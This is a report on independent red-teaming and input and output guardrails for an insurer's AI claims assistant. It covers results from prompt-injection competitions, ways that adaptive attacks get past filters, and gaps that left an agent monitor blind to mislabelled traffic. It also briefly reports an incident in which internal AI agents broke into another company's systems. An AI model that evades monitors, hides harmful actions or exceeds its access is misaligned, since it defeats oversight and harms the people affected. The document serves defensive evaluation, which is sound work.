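If the insurer's own product team reports that a week of attacks on the refund process failed, a reader may wonder how hard the team tried, since it wants to launch. A vendor selling a guardrail benefits when attacks succeed, at least until the insurer buys the guardrail. An independent red-teamer neither built the application nor sells the safeguards under test, and is free to report unwelcome results. Such testers cost more than software and work more slowly, so the insurer has to decide what to use them for.

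### What independence consists of

A tester's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tests, who may publish the results and who sells the fix.

Letting a company both choose and pay its own reviewer is risky. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk. A red-teaming firm that hopes for repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient with its client.

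Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay into a common fund whose administrator assigns the evaluators. A single insurer can't set up such a fund, but it can have its internal audit department, rather than the product manager, choose the testers and hold the budget. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside expert to review a regulated firm, and the firm pays even when the regulator picks the expert.

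*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that auditors' pay never depend on the result, that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. The insurer should also ask its red-teamers about shares in its model provider and guardrail vendor.

Testers also need some freedom to choose their tests, because if they work from the product team's list, they will mostly find what the team already expected. Permission to publish is harder to grant, since few insurers will let anyone describe an unfixed vulnerability in a live product. At a minimum, testers should be able to send their report to senior management without the product manager editing it.

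The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling repairs or advice to those they evaluate. The evaluator would describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the company has solved it. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more demand for independent testing but lose money under this rule.

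### How the options compare

The grades below are judgements about typical arrangements, and a good or bad contract can change them.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | Who sells the fix | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another internal team | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody | Low; moderate if the team reports to internal audit |
| Consultancy | Deployer | Both, by contract | Usually the deployer | Often the consultancy | Moderate if the contract bars it from selling repairs |
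| Academics | Grants or gifts | Researchers | Researchers | Nobody | High, but they may study something else |
| Bug bounty | Deployer, per accepted finding | Participants, within the deployer's scope | Depends on the programme's rules | Nobody | Moderate, because the deployer decides what counts |
| Public competition | Sponsors | Organiser sets the goals, participants choose the attacks | Organiser | Sometimes the organiser | Moderate to high |
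| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute | Institute, within its agreement | Nobody | High, but most deployers can't hire one |

An internal team can count as an independent red-teamer if it had no part in building the application and its manager can't suppress the results.

Microsoft supports academics while leaving them considerable freedom. In July 2026 it launched the External Red Team Alliance. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no deliverables attached. NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). Microsoft chose the recipients and can decline to give again, but it has no contractual control over what they find. The alliance also includes a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and regions who can take part in Microsoft's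 red teaming directly. These specialists work more like contractors, and Microsoft hasn't published the terms on which they may report their findings.

Unrestricted gifts are a poor way to get a specific product tested by a set date. The specialist network is a more useful model for the insurer, which could keep a short list of Turkish and Polish speakers, fraud investigators and former claims handlers to call on for a few days at a time.

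Government institutes concentrate on other problems. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with the US and UK institutes to test the company's most advanced models for risks to national security and large-scale public safety. The insurer can use their published methods and results, but it should not expect the institutes to test its refund process.

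### Competitions and bounties

Public competitions attract more attackers than any deployer could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes one that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts broke the agents' rules, and every model failed sometimes. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

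Gray Swan has repeated the exercise with a focus on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do harm and show no sign of it in its final reply. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 looks weaker when the results are counted by scenario, because attackers succeeded against it in 13 of 37.

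Both models are now old. The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which action to aim for, advantages a criminal would normally lack. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven. The insurer can use the results to help compare models, but not to predict how often its own assistant will fail.

Red-teaming results can depend heavily on a few inventive people. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. The most versatile worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An insurer looking for testers could contact the people at the top of a competition's leaderboard.

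The prizes totalled $171,800 in the first competition and $40,000 in the second, or about $86 per participant in each. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of building the scenarios. Such small prizes also mean that most participants were working for something other than a wage, and a sponsor can't tell them to spend another week on tedious work.

Competitions have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan makes an automated attack tool, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, co-wrote the 2026 paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and gave each participant a different set of aliases, which made it harder to favour or target a company. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the UK and US institutes the full data.

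Competitions normally use simulated applications and bug bounties usually target the real product, but the two are starting to merge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several model developers, for indirect injections against agents as companies ship them. A bounty on the insurer's live assistant would need strict limits, because participants may have to expose real claim data to prove that it can leak. The insurer could offer a test copy with invented customers instead.

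A bounty pays only for faults, which encourages participants to exaggerate how serious those faults are. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, because the insurer doesn't know whether 200 people tried for a month or three people tried for an hour. A bounty therefore works best as an addition after launch, when paid testers have removed the easy faults.

### Singapore's experiment with outside testers

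The best information on what an ordinary company needs to bring in outside testers comes from Singapore. In early 2025 the regulator IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers applications at banks, hospitals, an airport and other organisations. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application and had to test the application as well as the model inside it.

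Many of the pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours, spread over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases because deciding what to test took much of their time. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants struggled to find or create suitable test data. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five cases, as did slow or limited access to the application. In four cases, the testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application.

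Tests improved when deployers let testers see the steps inside an application. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspected scams, showed the testing firm Advai how its agent passed work from one step to the next, and Advai used this to refine its attacks. At Changi General Hospital, testers checked the final summary and also compared the facts that a model extracted from medical reports with the correct facts. This comparison helps developers see which step went wrong.

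The organisers chose not to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it means the pilot can't show whether outsiders found more than the deployers' own staff would have. The pilot does show that such pairings are practical and roughly how much time they take.

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025) reports that the sandbox also covers agents, data leakage and prompt injection. AI Verify Foundation states that taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

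Buyers still have little evidence for judging a testing firm's competence. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit such firms, which was due to begin in the third quarter, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues list similar efforts in the United States. California passed a law in September 2026 under which evaluators can apply for official designation, but deployers don't have to use designated evaluators. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

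### Dividing the work

Attack tools should handle repetitive work, such as replaying past findings and running a broad set of probes after every change. They are limited by what their makers and operators thought of, so the choice of tools determines which tests are possible. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* compares this to testing a bank's security, where lockpicks help a tester check the doors but look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff.

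Independent red-teamers should spend their time on work that the tools do badly, such as looking for failures that nobody has listed and testing the tools and guardrails themselves. In a tool's tests, a filter may stop 98% of injections, but that figure covers only the text that reaches the filter. If employees' claim notes enter the prompt by another path, the filter never checks them and its score stays at 98%.

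Experienced developers can miss this kind of gap. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the evaluator found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. For example, the system monitored only traffic with a certain label, so it missed traffic that was wrongly labelled. Another bug left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it. This is a single case at a company that volunteered, but it suggests that an outside evaluator can help even where the internal staff are very good.

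Outsiders should also check what the deployer and its vendors claim. They can test a statement such as "the assistant cannot refund more than €200" in an hour. They should also check statistical claims. In a guest article in the Singapore report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts would miss such a failure 37% of the time, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000. An insurer that relied on the smaller number would greatly overestimate the strength of its evidence.

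The insurer should run the tools first, so that it doesn't pay outside testers to find faults that a scanner can find overnight. But the testers should begin without seeing the tools' results, which might steer them to the same places. Afterwards they can study the results and look for gaps. The insurer then adds each fault they find to the tests that the tools repeat.

### An illustrative schedule

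The insurer might plan eleven weeks of work before launch. This number is invented for illustration and would change with the size of the application and the harm it could do.

| Stage | Weeks | Work | Insurer's person-days | Outsiders' person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and contract | 1–2 | The security lead, a lawyer and the lead tester agree on goals, access and reporting | 6 | 2 |
| First tool runs | 2–3 | Engineers connect the tools to the test copy and fix the obvious faults | 8 | 0 |
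| Attacks without inside knowledge | 4 | Two outsiders use ordinary customer accounts | 1 | 10 |
| Attacks with inside knowledge | 5–6 | The same two study the instructions, logs and tool results; claims handlers help them | 6 | 20 |
| Check of tools and guardrails | 7 | One outsider plants faults and looks for content that the guardrails never inspect | 2 | 5 |
| Report | 8 | The outsiders present their findings and managers respond | 3 | 4 |
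| Repairs | 8–10 | Developers fix the faults and rerun the tools | 20 | 0 |
| Retest | 11 | One outsider repeats the successful attacks and attacks the repairs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | | 48 | 46 |

At an assumed €1,500 a day, the independent red-teamers would cost €69,000, while the false promises of cover in the earlier example would cost the insurer about €110,000 a year.

The 94-day total is far more than the 6 to 13 working days that many pairs in Singapore needed. Most of those applications had a person checking the output, whereas the insurer's assistant reads customers' claims and pays out money on its own. If the assistant only answered questions from public policy documents, ten days of outside testing might be enough.

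After launch, the outside testers might return for five days each quarter, and after any major change. Replacing one of the two testers each year would bring in new ideas while keeping one who knows the system.

### Choosing a vendor

OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* in February 2026 to help buyers of testing services and automated tools tell thorough testing from "jailbreak-only" products. The table below turns some of its criteria, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, into questions the insurer could ask.

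| Question for the vendor | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What have you found that was specific to one client? | New findings from tests designed for that application | A stock collection of jailbreaks presented as original work |
| What do you examine besides the replies? | Tool calls, permissions, and memory that lasts between sessions | Only the model's text |
| How do you test conversations? | Attacks over many turns that others can reproduce | Single prompts |
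| How do you rate severity? | Published measures, linked to harm to the business | A score that nobody can explain |
| Who confirms serious findings? | A person | Only software |
| How much do you cover? | A list of what the test leaves out | "One click" or complete coverage |
| Where will our data go? | Exact storage periods, access rules and names of outside model providers | A general promise of confidentiality |

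usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), from a German security consultancy, calls the guide solid but criticises it on several points. It divides applications into simple and advanced ones, although even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The consultancy also thinks that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and too little to the websites, apps and servers around the AI. Since usd sells tests by human experts, the complaint about tools is convenient for it. But the complaint about categories is fair. The insurer's assistant looks like a customer chatbot, which OWASP puts in the simple class, and yet it pays refunds through a tool.

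Vendors can rehearse their answers, so a trial is more informative. The insurer could give two vendors the same test copy for two days, with a few planted faults that neither knows about, and compare their reports.

### When the tool's owner has something else to sell

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the tool's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting other providers' models. They reported that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, as had teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* explains that the $86 million figure in press reports is a valuation from July 2025.

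The purchase of Promptfoo gives OpenAI a reason to improve the tool and opportunities to favour itself. The owner of a testing tool decides which attacks run by default, how quickly new ones are added and which model judges the results. If its own models did badly on a new kind of attack, the owner could be slow to add it. If it operates a hosted version, it may also learn where its customers' applications and its competitors' models are weak. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done any of this.

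Like Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak are owned by companies that make their own models, Microsoft and NVIDIA respectively. An insurer that refused every tool with such an owner would lose the three best-known ones. Open source code reduces the risk, because anyone can read the tests and keep using an old version, but few buyers will check whether an attack is missing.

The insurer can take some inexpensive precautions that help more: running tools from two different owners, writing some private tests that neither owner has seen, and choosing a model judge from a different provider than the model under test. In the Singapore report, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC mentions possible bias when the judge and the application use the same family of models, though PwC had not observed it in its own work.

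The conflict is sharper when a company sells both tests and guardrails, because an alarming test result helps it sell the guardrail and a reassuring result after the sale helps it keep the customer. The insurer could therefore see a large improvement partly because the vendor tested less hard the second time. To avoid this, someone else should run the test before and after the purchase, with the same goals and effort.

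Consultancies can have similar ties. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A deployer should ask any consultancy which model providers and security vendors it has agreements with, and whether it earns commission on their products.

### What to put in the contract

Most advice on contracts with outside AI testers comes from work on the largest model developers. Charnock and colleagues wrote their advice for evaluators who work inside such companies, but much of it also suits an insurer.

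**Access.** The testers need the system instructions, the full logs with retrieved passages and tool results, and several test accounts with different permissions. They will also need things that nobody foresaw, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company grant further requests unless it can give the testers a specific reason to refuse. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents had broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the visit took six days instead of the planned two. The insurer might keep five paid days in reserve. If the insurer refuses access to part of the system or its records, the report should list that part as untested, so that nobody can pass a test by withholding evidence.

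**Data protection.** Logs and documents can include real people's details even in a test copy with invented customers. The contract can require testers to work on the insurer's own devices, forbid copies elsewhere and set a date for deleting notes. It should also name every outside model or service to which the testers may send data, because a tester who pastes a claim into a public chatbot to help write an attack leaks its contents.

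**Legal protection.** Attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so testers need written authorisation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from losing their accounts. Most importantly, the company alone should not decide what counts as good faith. The insurer could name an arbitrator for such disputes.

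An insurer can waive only its own rights, so the model provider may still suspend an account that sends it hundreds of jailbreak attempts, and the company that hosts the insurer's software may mistake them for a real attack. The insurer should get written permission from both companies before testing begins.

People without a contract also need protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or loss of access. Suppose a customer notices that changing a claim number opens someone else's file. The insurer should explain on a public page where to report the problem and promise not to sue anyone who reports in good faith and doesn't copy or misuse the data.

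**Disclosure.** The rules of engagement already cover critical findings. For the final report, the contract might give the insurer ten working days to correct factual errors and remove sensitive details such as passwords. Charnock and colleagues would let the evaluators keep editorial control, and the evaluators should state whether any removal affects their conclusions. After 90 days, a common period in software security, the testers might be allowed to publish a summary that doesn't help attackers. If the insurer won't agree to publication, it should not advertise the test as independent confirmation that the assistant is safe.

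The original price should include a retest, because it is tempting to skip one that is billed separately. Kalkar and colleagues add that any issues still unresolved after the retest should stay visible in the record.

**Reporting to management.** The testers should have the right to write directly to a named senior manager, such as the chief risk officer. If a critical finding is still unresolved after, say, ten working days, they may take it to the board's risk committee. The contract should not restrict any legal right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

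### The case for internal teams

A company could reasonably object that hiring outside red-teamers is too much trouble. Its own testers already have accounts, know how the business handles claims and can put questions directly to developers. They can test a change the day it is ready, while an outside firm may need weeks to agree on a contract. Internal testing also keeps customer data, and the knowledge testers gain, inside the company.

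The Singapore pilot supports part of this argument, since access and confidentiality were obstacles there. Kalkar and colleagues, who strongly favour independent evaluation, accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough and that the need depends on how the company uses the application. They also point out that an evaluation of one version may not apply to the next. An outsider's report from March is of little use for judging an assistant that has since been given a new model and two new tools, whereas an internal team can keep up with such changes.

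Outside red-teamers may think much like the people who built the system. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that many AI evaluators share social circles and views about risk with the staff of the companies they evaluate. An insurer might get a fresher view from one of its own fraud investigators than from a consultancy full of the model provider's former employees.

Internal testers find it harder than independent ones to report unwelcome results, because they have to keep working with the developers. They also share the company's assumptions, for example that only employees can write to the claims database. These problems matter most when a failure would be severe and the people who benefit from the launch would not bear the loss.

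For the insurer, that suggests using its own staff and tools for most of the testing, including pranks, wording and routine updates. It should pay outsiders to attack the refund process and the routes to customers' claims, where a missed fault could cost far more than the test. It also needs outsiders whenever it wants a regulator, a business partner or its own board to rely on the result. A company that can't afford 46 days of outside testing could still buy five to check the two or three assertions it would least like to be wrong about.

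## Guardrails that screen inputs and outputs

Red teaming may show that a fake invoice can get claim data out of the insurer's assistant, but the insurer relies on its guardrails to catch such invoices when nobody is testing. The guardrails stop many crude attacks, but they also flag honest customers, and a persistent attacker can often get past them.

### Where a check can sit

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a filter on the customer's message doesn't check the text of retrieved documents, and that a filter on the reply can't keep an injection from reaching the model. The insurer therefore needs checks in several places. The last column of the table lists suggestions for what its assistant could do if a check doesn't finish in time.

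| Place | What a check there can catch | What it can't see | If the check times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Jailbreaks and typed injections | Instructions in invoices or claim notes | Answer general questions, but with no access to tools |
| Uploaded files and retrieved passages | Hidden instructions | What the customer will ask about the file later | Leave the text out of the prompt and send the file to a claims handler |
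| Reply | Leaked data, abuse, outside links, promises that the policy terms don't support | Payments the assistant has already made | Hold the reply and offer a human |
| Tool call | A refund above €200, or a claim that belongs to someone else | Whether the customer's story is true | Don't carry out the call |

Where a check runs also affects how long customers wait. In *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that the same detection model caused more delay when it ran after the main model than before it, because it had to wait for the complete reply. A check on the customer's message can run while the main model is writing, so the customer hardly notices it, but the assistant must still hold back any refund until the check has finished.

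Companies can add a guardrail without rewriting the application. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) places an open-source guardrail toolkit in a proxy that inspects an agent's requests, which leaves the agent's code unchanged. A proxy checks only the traffic that passes through it, so testers should look for traffic that bypasses it.

### Rules, classifiers and model judges

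The simplest checks are fixed rules that match patterns, such as a card number in a reply or an image address outside the insurer's own website. They work well when the forbidden content has a definite form, but an attacker can get past a list of suspicious phrases by rewording the request.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples and gives each text a score. It can detect new wordings of familiar attacks, but it may do badly on kinds of text missing from its training data.

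Model judges can check live traffic as well as test results. They can apply the insurer's own rules without thousands of training examples, for instance by checking whether a reply promises cover that the retrieved terms exclude. But a judge is itself a language model that reads untrusted text, so a prompt injection may influence it.

Decision models, a recent kind of language model, fall between classifiers and judges. They take a question and a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven of them in November and compared them with ordinary language models.

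| Kind of check | Measured delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | About 2 ms (Ahmed and colleagues) | Staff time to maintain the rules |
| Small trained classifier | About 18 ms (Ahmed and colleagues) | Labelled examples and retraining |
| Decision model | 23 to 823 ms (Delaunay) | A graphics processor, or a fee per request |
| Model judge, short structured answer | About 1 second (Delaunay, 4-billion-parameter model) | Fees or computing time for every text it reads and writes |
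| Model judge that reasons in writing first | About 29 seconds (the same model) | The same, for much more text |

Delaunay used a single graphics card. A large data centre would be faster, but the differences between the kinds of guardrail would remain. Costs add up because the checks run on every message and reply. If each judgement costs a tenth of a cent and an average conversation has six messages and six replies, the insurer would pay €600 a day.

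The wording of a rule also affects how accurately a judge applies it. Delaunay asked models whether emergency patients needed immediate care, and most said yes for urgent cases that could wait a little. When the question stated which cases to exclude, accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points for all five of the larger models tested with both wordings. An insurer that asks "Does this reply promise cover?" should add that explaining how to file a claim doesn't count as a promise.

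Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products, five of which have open-source editions. Akamai Firewall for AI and Cloudflare AI Security for Apps can filter traffic at the edge of the network, where they usually can't inspect the passages that a search component adds later. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure's Prompt Shields are cloud services that an application can call. Amazon's service can also check replies for unsupported statements, and Azure's can screen documents for injections. Companies can run open models such as Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and PIGuard on their own computers.

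### When a check runs out of time

An application fails open if it continues when a guardrail doesn't return a result, and fails closed if it stops. Failing open keeps the service running when the guardrail breaks down, but it also lets through any attack that makes the guardrail time out.

In Delaunay's audit, an ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters served as a guardrail. It reasoned in writing about 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries, with a limit of 2,048 tokens for each answer. It ran out of tokens on 63 queries, 59 of them attacks. When it finished, its verdict was correct 96.6% of the time. But the test counted cut-off answers as "harmless", so the guardrail caught only 55% of the attacks.

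If the test had counted cut-off answers as alarms, the same guardrail would have caught 142 of the 150 attacks, or about 95%. It would also have flagged four harmless queries, or 2.7%. At that rate, the insurer would get over 1,300 false alarms a day.

The insurer can therefore make a different choice for each place. A refund should wait until the check finishes, but a question about which documents to send can go ahead without it. Testers can confirm that refunds wait by disconnecting the guardrail on the test copy and asking for one. They should also send very long files, because a check may work on a one-page invoice but time out on a hundred-page report.

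### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 50,000 daily conversations are hostile. A detector catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 45 true alarms and, from the 49,950 harmless conversations, about 500 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 45 ÷ (45 + 500) ≈ 8%

Catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, because almost all the traffic is harmless. When comparing two detectors for a busy application, the insurer should look at the false positive rate first.

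In a typical test where half the items are attacks, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A seller can truthfully report that figure, even though 11 out of 12 alarms will concern honest customers when the buyer uses the detector.

It also matters whether the 1% applies to each message or each conversation. If it applies to each message, and the detector checks six messages per conversation with independent errors, it will flag nearly 6% of harmless conversations, or about 2,900 a day.

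Because so many alarms are false, the assistant should respond mildly to any single one. If it ended every flagged conversation, it would turn away 500 honest customers to stop 45 attackers. It could instead continue without the refund tool, or ask the customer to rephrase the question.

### Adding a second filter

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time only if their errors are independent. The share of attacks that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second also misses. If the second filter misses half of what got past the first, 5% of attacks get past both. For the insurer, this means two or three hostile conversations get through each day instead of one every two days.

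Filters are more likely to make the same mistakes if they screen the same text and were trained on similar examples, so checks in different places have a better chance of catching what the others miss. Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of three layers on 284 attacks against a chatbot that ran on three older models. The first layer screened the user's message, the second scanned retrieved passages and labelled each part of the prompt by its origin, and the third checked the reply.

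| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if the layers worked independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Message | 44.2% | |
| Retrieved content | 51.8% | |
| Reply | 38.6% | |
| Message and retrieved content | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Message and reply | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Retrieved content and reply | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The last column is the product of the shares of successful attacks that each layer lets through on its own. Together, the three layers blocked more attacks than they would have if they failed independently, probably because some layers caught attacks that the others could not detect. However, the attacks came from a fixed list, and nobody revised them to get past all three layers.

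Adding filters also adds false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.8% for all three layers but 5.1% for the message layer alone. This is odd, because a harmless message blocked by the first layer stays blocked even if later layers would pass it. They suggest the rate is lower because the second layer leaves fewer injections for the third to examine, but that can't explain a lower rate on harmless queries. The insurer should expect the rate to rise with each filter and measure it directly.

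Testers can check two filters for shared errors by running both on the same few hundred attacks and counting how many get past both. This takes little extra work and is more informative than multiplying the miss rates that vendors advertise.

### What recent comparisons found

Delaunay's test of injection detection shows how much a result depends on the threshold, the score above which a guardrail raises an alarm. Half of the 150 attacks tried to extract a secret, and the other half tried to override instructions. Half of the harmless queries contained suspicious terms such as "password". The table gives the share of attacks that each model caught at its default threshold and at a threshold chosen to give a 1% false positive rate.

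| Model | Default threshold | 1% false positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 61% | 61% | 58 ms |
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 23% | 44 ms |
| d1-3B | 57% | 81% | 23 ms |
| Tev1-4B | 73% | 96% | 127 ms |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 79% | 341 ms |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 82% | 99% | 60 ms |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 99% | 823 ms |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary model, one-token answer | 52% | 95% | 111 ms |
| Gemma4-8B, ordinary model, one-token answer | 67% | 97% | 79 ms |

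The first seven are decision models. With a tuned threshold, the best of them were hardly better than ordinary models limited to a one-token answer, so a company that already runs a suitable small model may not need a decision model. None of the models with at least 3 billion parameters raised a false alarm at the default threshold, but zero in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%, or 1,200 false alarms a day at the insurer. Delaunay also warns that the thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate depended on only one or two borderline queries.

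*TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on harmful content rather than injection. Four models responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and the researchers kept 5,000 responses. Each response included a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The guardrails judged the prompt, the trace and the final response. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 100.

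The best scores were 91 on prompts, 86 on final responses and 84 on reasoning traces. Many models were much less consistent across the three. WildGuard scored 86 on prompts but 70 on final responses and 60 on traces, so a guardrail's good result on user messages doesn't show that it can check replies well. Newer or larger versions weren't always better. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 67 on prompts, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 73.

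Even the best guardrail scored below 15 out of 100 at quoting the words that justified its verdicts, so a claims handler who reviews an alarm shouldn't rely on the guardrail's explanation. The correct labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. Because the test concerns harms such as extremism and hate speech, it doesn't show whether a guardrail can recognise a false promise of flood cover.

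Guardrails can wrongly flag harmless text that contains alarming words, which is a particular problem for an insurer, whose customers write about fires, thefts and deaths. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on harmless prompts, such as how to kill a mosquito. The smallest Granite Guardian model wrongly flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but at the standard threshold it did badly at detecting unsafe content in the other tests. Lek and colleagues' own guardrail flagged 12% and had the best average F1 score, by less than 0.1 points.

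A detector's performance can also depend on the format of the text. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested ten detectors on emails and tables that contained injections. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables, so it could miss many injections in documents such as invoices, which are mostly tables. Three others caught every injected email, but their reported precision implies that they also flagged over half of the harmless prompts.

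Mozilla.ai considered PIGuard the best because it caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% in tables. But its precision implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which would mean roughly 13,000 false alarms a day at the insurer. The real number could be quite different, since the harmless prompts came from a general safety dataset rather than ordinary emails or invoices.

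Mozilla.ai also used two models to judge whether an agent's tool calls were correct. Neither was built for this task, and neither had an F1 score above 0.5 out of 1. Three runs of one judge on the same data often gave different results. For a rule as definite as the refund limit, a line of ordinary code is faster and more reliable.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests by Delaunay and Mozilla.ai used fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) shows that the results of such tests may indicate little about how well a defence stops attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used automated methods that revised each attack in response to the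 defence, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Four of the defences were filters. An automated search got past three of them in over 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, which was Mozilla.ai's favourite, in 71%. Combining filters didn't solve the problem. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

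Many of the successful injections read like ordinary business text, so a filter that flagged them would also flag much legitimate correspondence. Better training may reduce this problem, but a legitimate invoice can also contain an instruction such as "pay to the new account", and the wording alone doesn't show whether it is fraudulent.

The experiment deliberately favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and when the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken and did not measure how much a criminal would have to spend. The models and filters are also more than a year old.

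Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in older jailbreak guardrails. An adaptive attack spread over several messages succeeded 91% of the time against an unprotected Llama 3 model, and at least 85% of the time against all but one of the guardrails. Guardrails that took the conversation into account did no better.

Some later defences, including the retrained models in the PIPETTE study, have withstood adaptive attacks better, but the insurer could not add retraining to a rented model the way it could add a filter.

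### When filters help and when they mislead

Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and that good results on fixed tests create a false sense of security. Which finding matters more to the insurer depends on how sophisticated the attacker is.

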